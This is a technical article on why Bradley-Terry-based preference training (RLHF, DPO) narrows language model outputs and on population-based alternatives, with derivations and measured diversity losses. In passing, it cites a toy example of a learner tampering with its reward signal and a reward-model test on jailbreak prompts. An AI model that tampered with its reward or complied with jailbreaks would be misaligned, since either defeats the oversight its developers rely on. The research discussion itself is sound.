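# Quality-diversity search and multi-objective selection as alternatives to gradient-based preference optimisation

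## What is being optimised, and what counts as a preference mode?

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model so that people like its answers better. By then the model can already continue text and usually follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and an algorithm turns their comparisons into a single score. Gradient descent then raises that score by making many small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

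People do not all like the same answers, and a model trained on one score can converge on the answers most of them like. Some researchers have therefore turned to evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models instead of improving one. Multi-objective selection compares members of the population on several scores without combining them into one. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that behave differently and are each good of their kind. A preference mode is a distinct kind of behaviour that some people or criteria favour, and mode coverage is the share of those modes that a model or set of models serves adequately. The open question is whether population-based selection covers more modes than gradient training, and if so, why.

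### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference optimisation starts with preference pairs. A model receives a prompt $x$ and produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a human labeller picks the better one. The winner is usually written $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two responses. Even trained labellers often disagree, and the same paper cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from earlier labelling projects.

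Most methods then assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If 70% of labellers prefer coffee to tea, the gap between the two scores is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If 51% prefer it, the gap is 0.04. The formula doesn't represent the reason for the split, so the gap is 0.85 whether 30% of people always want tea or everyone wants tea three days in ten.

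Nobody observes $r$ directly, so developers fit a neural network to stand in for it, the reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the dataset of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss falls as the network scores winners further above losers.

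RLHF then trains the language model itself. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. For a given prompt, the KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model before preference training. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the trained model favours answers that were unlikely under the reference model. The positive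 number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised.

Researchers disagree about what this penalty does to variety. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say it keeps answers varied and stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Xiao and colleagues argue that it passes the reference model's bias on to the trained model, and that in extreme cases minority preferences end up with almost no probability, an outcome they call preference collapse.

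DPO, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact optimum, and solving its formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

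$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before. A gradient step on this loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Like RLHF, DPO assumes one score per answer and produces one model.

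### Evolutionary algorithms and the Pareto front

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. It starts with a set of candidates, often random ones, and measures how good each is. Better candidates become parents more often. Crossover combines material from two parents into a new candidate, and mutation adds small random changes. The algorithm then selects the next generation from the old and new candidates, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. For language models, the candidate can be an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of adapters. The algorithm needs many measurements but no derivatives, so even a yes-or-no safety classifier can serve as an objective. Selection on a single score tends to fill the population with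 candidates similar to the current best, so designers add selection criteria that favour variety, such as crowding distance, which measures how isolated a candidate's scores are.

With several objectives, "better" needs a definition, and the standard one is Pareto dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, write this condition out for language models. For models $M_1$ and $M_2$ and objectives $o_1, \dots, o_n$, it reads $o_i(M_1) \ge o_i(M_2)$ for every $i$, and $o_j(M_1) > o_j(M_2)$ for some $j$. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates. Take four hypothetical models with these scores:

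| Model | Helpfulness | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A, B and C each dominate D, but none of those three dominates another, so they form the front.

The alternative is scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum. With equal weights, A and B score 0.75 and C scores 0.70. C cannot win under any weights, because A or B always scores at least 0.75. Selection by dominance keeps C, but that does not show that anyone wants it. Sorensen and colleagues note that the set of models without a Pareto improvement can be quite large, so dominance may not narrow the choice much. They accept that a developer may need to combine objectives for a particular use, and ask that the combination be explicit. In common practice, the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the mix of training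 data and labellers' vague preferences.

### Four meanings of "mode"

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. Work on preference training uses the word in at least four senses, and the drinks prompt can illustrate each.

A mode can mean a kind of answer within one model's output distribution. If a model is asked 1,000 times to suggest a drink and answers coffee 900 times, tea 80 times and water 20 times, each drink can be counted as a mode. Sorensen and colleagues write of "types (or modes) of answers", and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes mode collapse as the tendency of a trained policy to concentrate on a single solution. The number of modes depends on how someone groups the answers, since espresso and latte could count as one mode or two.

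That difficulty has produced a dispute. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and saw two clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a similar test with 15 newer models and twelve topics. Their clustering methods found from 4 to 52 clusters per topic. When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, 80.5% of the answers used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest were a long tail of rarer images. So nearly the same experiment can yield two modes, dozens of modes, or one dominant mode with a tail. The last description seems the most informative for this prompt, because it is based on the content of the answers and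 gives the share for each image.

In a second sense, a mode is the set of preferences shared by a group of people. In an office where most of the staff want coffee and a few cannot stand it, each group's preferences form a mode. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studies such a case with film reviews, where a majority wants positive sentiment and cares little about length, while a minority wants concise text and is indifferent to sentiment. It shows that fitting one reward model averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their size. Suppose that 80% of the office picks coffee over tea nine times in ten, and the other 20% picks it one time in ten. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and the Bradley-Terry score will reproduce that figure although it matches neither group. The groups need not correspond to kinds of answer. Both might be happy with water,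 and a group's favourite drink might never occur in the model's output.

A preference mode can also mean a trade-off between objectives. Suppose two models both suggest an Irish coffee, but one gives the recipe at once and the other first asks whether the person drinks alcohol or takes any medicine. The first is more helpful and the second more cautious, so they occupy different regions of the Pareto front. The same person may want the first model on a Friday evening and the second when asking on behalf of a teenage cousin. Trade-offs vary continuously, so someone has to divide the front into cells to count the modes, and a finer grid yields more of them.

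The fourth meaning concerns the model's weights. If the training loss is a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height, a basin is a valley. Networks that start from different random weights reliably end in different basins, which the literature on ensembles, including *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), calls modes. Yet two models in different basins may both suggest coffee every time. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) explains that symmetries among the weights even allow different settings to compute exactly the same function. Models with different preferences can also share a basin. Training runs that separate only after a certain early point tend to be linearly mode-connected, meaning that one can blend their weights in any proportion without a large rise in loss. Adapters on one frozen base model share far more than an early stretch of training, so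 an adapter that prefers coffee and one that prefers tea may well lie in the same basin.

A basin of weights therefore counts as a preference mode only if the models in it behave differently from models elsewhere. Guo and colleagues switch between meanings of the term. They motivate their method with neglected minority preferences, but define modes as basins of local optima that satisfy different subsets of preferences. Their archive stores adapters by their scores on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which makes it a collection of trade-offs. Their coverage measure counts the clusters of prompts on which accuracy exceeds 60%, so it covers kinds of question rather than kinds of answer. They also suggest that adapters from a common base may share one connected basin, in which case their definition would count those adapters as a single mode. An improvement under one of these meanings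 does not establish an improvement under the others.

### One varied model or a set of models

Suppose 70 of 100 people want coffee and 30 want tea. A model that always suggests coffee pleases 70 of them. A model that suggests coffee 70% of the time and tea 30% of the time pleases only 58 on average, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Two models, one for each drink, please all 100 if someone directs each person to the right one. More varied output therefore doesn't necessarily satisfy more people, and varying one model's answers is not equivalent to keeping several models that each answer differently.

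A single model can still do better than draw at random. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning that it represents diverse values and perspectives. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, presents all the reasonable answers, so it offers both coffee and tea in one reply. A steerable model reflects whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, so it suggests tea if told that the person dislikes coffee. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, as the 70-to-30 model above does. This suits simulating an opinion survey better than helping one customer choose a drink. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward models tailored to particular users as one way to make a model steerable.

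Either a set of models or a single model can present several views. Modular Pluralism, a system from 2024, combined a base model with several community-specific models and used another model to merge their views into one reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give all the views itself. This avoids the work of running and coordinating several models. A set keeps its specialists separate, but someone has to decide which model answers which user, and the models have to actually differ. Jiang and colleagues warn that ensembles may lack true diversity when their members share training and alignment data or methods. That concern clearly applies to adapters on a common base model.

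The distinction also affects comparisons between evolution and gradient descent. A run of EvoPref returns more than 100 adapters, while each gradient method in the same comparison returns one model, so some of the difference in coverage could come from the number of models. Developers can also train several models by gradient descent, using different data or different weights on the objectives, and an evolutionary algorithm can optimise a single score and return only its best candidate. "Population-based selection" therefore combines a method of searching the space of model weights, a method of judging candidates on several scores, and a decision to keep many of them. If the evolved populations do cover more modes, any of the three could be responsible, but only the search method requires giving up gradients.

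## Why can a Bradley-Terry objective end in a single mode?

A training objective determines which model scores best, and an optimiser such as gradient descent searches for that model. If the best-scoring model always gives the same answer, a better optimiser will only find that model more reliably. It therefore helps to work out what the best-scoring model looks like before comparing ways of finding it. Until the discussion turns to groups of people, "mode" means a kind of answer within one model's output, such as coffee or tea.

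### Maximising the average score

Suppose 51% of labellers prefer coffee to tea, and the reward model reproduces that split exactly. Coffee's score is then 0.04 higher than tea's. If a model suggests coffee with probability $p$, its average score is tea's score plus $0.04p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. The highest-scoring model always suggests coffee, just as it would if 99% of labellers preferred it. The size of the score gap affects only how fast gradient descent reaches this result.

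Xiao and colleagues prove the general case, that without a penalty the optimum gives a highest-scoring answer with probability one. They call the result "almost trivial" because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest value.

### Adding the KL penalty

Standard RLHF subtracts the KL penalty from the average reward, which changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

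where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective for one prompt as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $e^{r_1 - r_2}$ is the ratio of labellers who prefer $y_1$ to those who prefer $y_2$, so

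$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} \times \left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60% of labellers prefer coffee, the ratio in brackets is 1.5. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that suggests each drink half the time, the trained model suggests coffee 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and coffee's share rises to 98.3%. If $\beta = 1$ but the reference model suggests coffee only 10% of the time, the odds of the trained model suggesting coffee are 1.5 divided by 9, so coffee's share is 14.3% even though most labellers prefer it. The table gives coffee's share after training for other combinations.

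| Coffee's share in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.1% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% |

Only one cell in the table matches the labellers' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call the mismatch an algorithmic bias and stress that it remains even when the reward model is perfect. It disappears in general only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every answer equal probability. The mismatch is a bias only if a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. Doing so does not please the most people, as the earlier 70-to-30 example showed.

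The table also helps to settle the disagreement over whether the penalty protects variety. The penalty preserves more variety than having no penalty, since tea keeps some probability in every cell, but it can still leave either drink with far less probability than the labellers' preferences warrant. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards one answer to maximising average reward, and describes the KL term as an opposing force that developers must tune carefully.

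How much the reference model matters depends on how uneven its probabilities are. In experiments with the open language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and divided the reference model's probability for the first by the sum of its probabilities for both. Most of these ratios were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were spread much more evenly. Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the cause but suggest response length. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. If each token has a probability of about one half, twenty extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely.

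This explanation weakens the link to preference modes. The experiment compared exact strings, and a model can suggest tea in thousands of wordings. If all those wordings have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the result depends on tea's total share in the reference model. A lopsided ratio between two particular sentences doesn't show that the reference model rarely suggests tea.

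Xiao and colleagues also considered replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence. An f-divergence applies a convex function $f$ to the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and averages the result over the reference model's answers. At the optimum, an answer's probability is still its reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward, so the reference model's bias remains. With f-divergences other than KL, the output generally doesn't match the labellers' preferences, even when the reference model is uniform and $\beta = 1$.

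### Weak penalties and tied rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to study when an optimum is multimodal, which they informally define as giving high probability to every high-reward answer. They find that the optimum is often not multimodal in two common settings.

One cause is a weak KL penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the optimal policy makes the better answer $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. Answers with rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 might both be good, but the second would get practically all the probability.

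The other setting is a tie, which is common in mathematics and similar tasks because developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every incorrect answer 0. Two correct answers then have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of $\beta$. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't increase the rarer answer's share of the correct ones.

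Unequal rewards can offset unequal reference probabilities, but only over a limited range of $\beta$. In the drinks example with a 10% reference share for coffee, the two drinks become equally likely at $\beta = 0.185$. Coffee's share lies between 25% and 75% only if $\beta$ is between about 0.12 and 0.37. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same calculation in a simulation with two regions that had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The predicted switch in the model's preference was at about $\beta = 0.132$, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

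A possible alternative is to reverse the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's answers and is known as reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, and a common intuition holds that it makes the trained model cover everything the reference model covers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

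The constant $\Lambda$ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with tied rewards again keep their reference ratio, and a weak penalty again favours the top answer, but the concentration is much gentler. For the 60-to-40 preference with an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, forward KL gives coffee 89%, against 98.3% under reverse KL. At $\beta = 0.01$, tea still has about 1.2%, while under reverse KL its share is below one in $10^{17}$. At moderate settings, forward KL can leave a minority answer with a substantially larger share, but it doesn't guarantee coverage.

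### Pairs with only one label

DPO has a further problem when each pair has only one label. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has raised $\log[\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)]$ above its value in the reference model. The DPO loss for that pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows, so no finite ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's minimises it.

With 100 labels for the same pair, split 60 to 40, the loss would have a minimum at $m = 0.405/\beta$. For an even reference and $\beta = 0.1$, that gives the same 98.3% as before. With only one label, the observed preference is 100%, even though 40 of the 100 people would have chosen the other answer. To assign that label a probability of 99% with $\beta = 0.1$, the model must multiply the winner-to-loser ratio by $99^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$. A larger $\beta$ reduces the ratio needed for a given fit, but no positive $\beta$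 puts an upper limit on the ratio.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues demonstrated the risk in a synthetic bandit experiment, a toy problem of choosing among fixed options. DPO was prone to overfitting there, while their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), could avoid it. IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its loss for a pair is $(\beta m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which is lowest at a finite value, $m = 1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this minimum raises the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the winner still ends up with 99.3% of their combined probability.

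In practice, DPO ratios don't grow without end. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so opposing labels on similar prompts partly cancel. The loss also depends only on the ratio between two answers, so training can lower it by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The freed probability may go to an answer that nobody labelled. The unbounded loss therefore pushes ratios towards extremes but doesn't determine how much variety the final model has.

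The reward model in RLHF has a version of the same weakness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the Bradley-Terry loss may have no minimum, so they add a penalty on large scores to guarantee one. Xiao and colleagues stopped training their reward model early to avoid the related problem of over-optimising it.

### When the data hide who disagrees

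The calculations for RLHF assumed that the reward model represents the labellers' preferences correctly. When groups of people disagree and the data don't record who belongs to which group, a single score has to merge their preferences. In this case, each mode is the set of preferences that one group shares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data and that all pairs of answers are equally likely to be compared. In Borda voting, a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another answer.

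Suppose 60% of an office ranks coffee first, tea second and water last, while the other 40% ranks tea first, water second and coffee last. Coffee beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. Tea wins 40% of comparisons with coffee and all comparisons with water, for an average of 0.7. Water's average is 0.2. Tea therefore gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and the fitted scores imply that about 58% of people prefer it to coffee, when only 40% do. If the reference model suggests each drink equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model would suggest tea about 95% of the time.

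*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda voting, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head. This failure also means that collapse need not favour the majority. Tea is a compromise that nobody in the office ranks last, but coffee would have won if the developers had left water out of the comparisons.

Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Those users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, while a minority need that information to see how they could afford college. Mentioning the grants does more good on average, but the answer that mentions them has a lower Borda count because more people choose the other one. They prove that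 no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer.

Giving labellers different instructions can have the same effect as collecting labels from different groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot respond harmfully. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. Training on both averaged the labels and gave 25.1%, so the resulting score met neither standard.

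Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower bound on what a group loses. They compare the model trained on the pooled reward with a model trained for group $u$ alone, and judge both by that group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The difference satisfies

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $\lambda_\psi$, $L_\pi$ and $D$ are constants of the mathematical set-up. At the same $\epsilon$, the bound is 1.8 times as high for a group that supplies 10% of the feedback as for one that supplies half. The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, which it always is when there are only two groups and they disagree. With more groups, $\epsilon$ is positive only if some other group's preferences differ more from this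 group's than from anyone else's, so the theorem doesn't cover every minority.

The film-review experiment fits the theorem less neatly than it first appears to. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored the minority's preference for concise text. But the majority cared little about length, so short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups. Suppose the minority is 20% of labellers and picks the shorter of two equally positive reviews nine times in ten, while the majority picks at random. Labellers overall then pick the shorter review 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time, so it still gets the higher score. Averaging weakened the minority's preference without reversing it, so something else must have contributed, such as errors in the reward model or regularisation towards the reference model.

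Where groups do conflict, part of the gap comes from giving everyone the same answers, and no choice of objective would remove that part.

### Is the objective or the optimiser responsible?

None of these derivations relies on gradient descent. They assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best distribution. The 2026 conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues) concludes that the objective causes the collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem likewise applies to any technique that searches for the answer with the highest learned score.

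An evolutionary algorithm that ranks adapters by average reward minus the same KL penalty would therefore have the same best candidate as RLHF. If it ranks them by average reward alone, then when preferences split 51 to 49, the best candidate always suggests coffee. Ranking by the DPO loss would favour ever larger ratios on pairs with one label. Switching from gradients to mutation and crossover removes none of the five causes. Some gradient-based remedies, such as preference-matching regularisation, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA) and MaxMin training, change the objective instead.

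The optimiser can still affect where a training run ends. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Because the rewards tie, the optimum keeps the two numbers in their original ratio. Yet across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed to a single number. Most ended on 1, which the original model already preferred, so some apparently ended on 2. The objective cannot explain a run that ends on 2, because its optimum never favours the less likely of two tied answers. Chance is a plausible explanation, since a few batches with more 2s than usual would reinforce 2 more, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance. Small evolving populations can also lose equally good variants by chance.

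A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributes more of the collapse to the update rule. It describes an alternative called ACTDE, which stops reinforcing an action once the predicted value matches the reward received. In its example, eating pizza earns a reward of 10 and tampering with the reward signal earns 100. The learner doesn't collapse onto tampering, even though it starts out choosing it 99% of the time. The example uses a small table of actions instead of a language model. ACTDE also settles short of the highest average reward, so it in effect has a different objective, and the example doesn't show that the standard objective has a varied optimum.

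Stopping training early is a simpler way to avoid reaching the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, but point out that the target of training remains biased. An evolutionary search that kept more variety only because it had made less progress would have the same limitation.

### When collapse does not follow

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the closed-form optimum to argue that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as $10^{-43}$, and a user who asks for a drink suggestion a thousand times will almost certainly never see an answer that unlikely.

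A minority answer keeps a useful share only if the reference model already gives it one and $\beta$ is large enough relative to the differences in reward. The value of $\beta$ means little without the reward scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models often overfit their training data, in which case $\beta$ can help calibrate the scores. If overfitting had made the reward gap between coffee and tea ten times too large, $\beta = 10$ with a reference model split evenly between them would restore the 60-to-40 split.

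A concentrated model can also serve several groups. Each prompt has its own optimum, so a model can put almost all its probability on one response to each prompt and still be steerable. The highest-scoring response might also be an Overton-pluralistic one that covers both drinks. When a question has one correct answer, developers want concentration. Xiao and colleagues ask models to match people's preferences only where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

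## How much narrowing has been measured in models trained on preferences?

Theory describes the optimum of preference training, but training runs stop before they reach it. Researchers measure how much variety a trained model has lost by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them. In the studies of text, "mode" again means a kind of answer within one model's output.

Narrowing can be measured in wording, in content, or in how well the spread of answers matches that of human answers. A model could recommend coffee in fifty different sentences, varying its wording but not its content. Another could suggest coffee, tea and water equally often in an office where nobody wants water, so its content would be varied but wouldn't match what people want.

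### Before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions and measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct word sequences, corrected for length. The second converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and takes one minus the average cosine similarity between embeddings. The third uses a classifier to check how often statements from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

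RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied in wording and meaning, but made no meaningful difference on the contradiction measure. Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each post to see whether the model wrote similarly whatever the input. RLHF reduced variety across posts too, though by much less. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so the use of a reward model can't fully explain that loss.

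Initial experiments on general instructions found no meaningful differences in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Raising $\beta$ lowered both the quality of the summaries and their variety. A larger $\beta$ should have kept the model closer to the more varied fine-tuned version, so this result is hard to explain unless training ended some distance from the optimum.

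### More varied wording, less varied content

In a more recent study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, from the start of this process. Olmo 3's developers had released a copy after each training stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Two of the finished models were Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly.

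Average diversity of meaning, measured as one minus cosine similarity, fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Diversity of wording stayed the same or increased. On story prompts, Think's diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

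Kirk and colleagues found that variety in both wording and content fell, but they started from a fine-tuned model rather than a base model. Base models often repeat phrases when sampled at a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Some of the increase they found in varied wording may therefore be a drop in repetition, and the loss of varied content may be larger than they measured.

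Think lost 78% of its diversity of meaning on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics. Its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, whereas Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers reflected several viewpoints or were merely inconsistent. They also note that their measures can detect narrowing but not which perspectives have disappeared.

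### Which stage of training causes the loss?

The Olmo releases allow a comparison between stages. The table shows how much diversity of meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
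| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity before it was trained on any preference pairs. Its fine-tuning data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to this narrow range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned version of Think and used examples from a wider range of sources. This raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, and DPO then reduced it to 39%.

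DPO thus removed 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct. The two lines also used somewhat different preference pairs, and some of Instruct's came from GPT's judgements, but DPO probably had little effect on Think mainly because little variety was left to remove. The reinforcement learning stage in Think and Instruct rewarded answers that a program could check and had no KL penalty, so it is weak evidence about RLHF. RL-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept most of the variety but was less accurate. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

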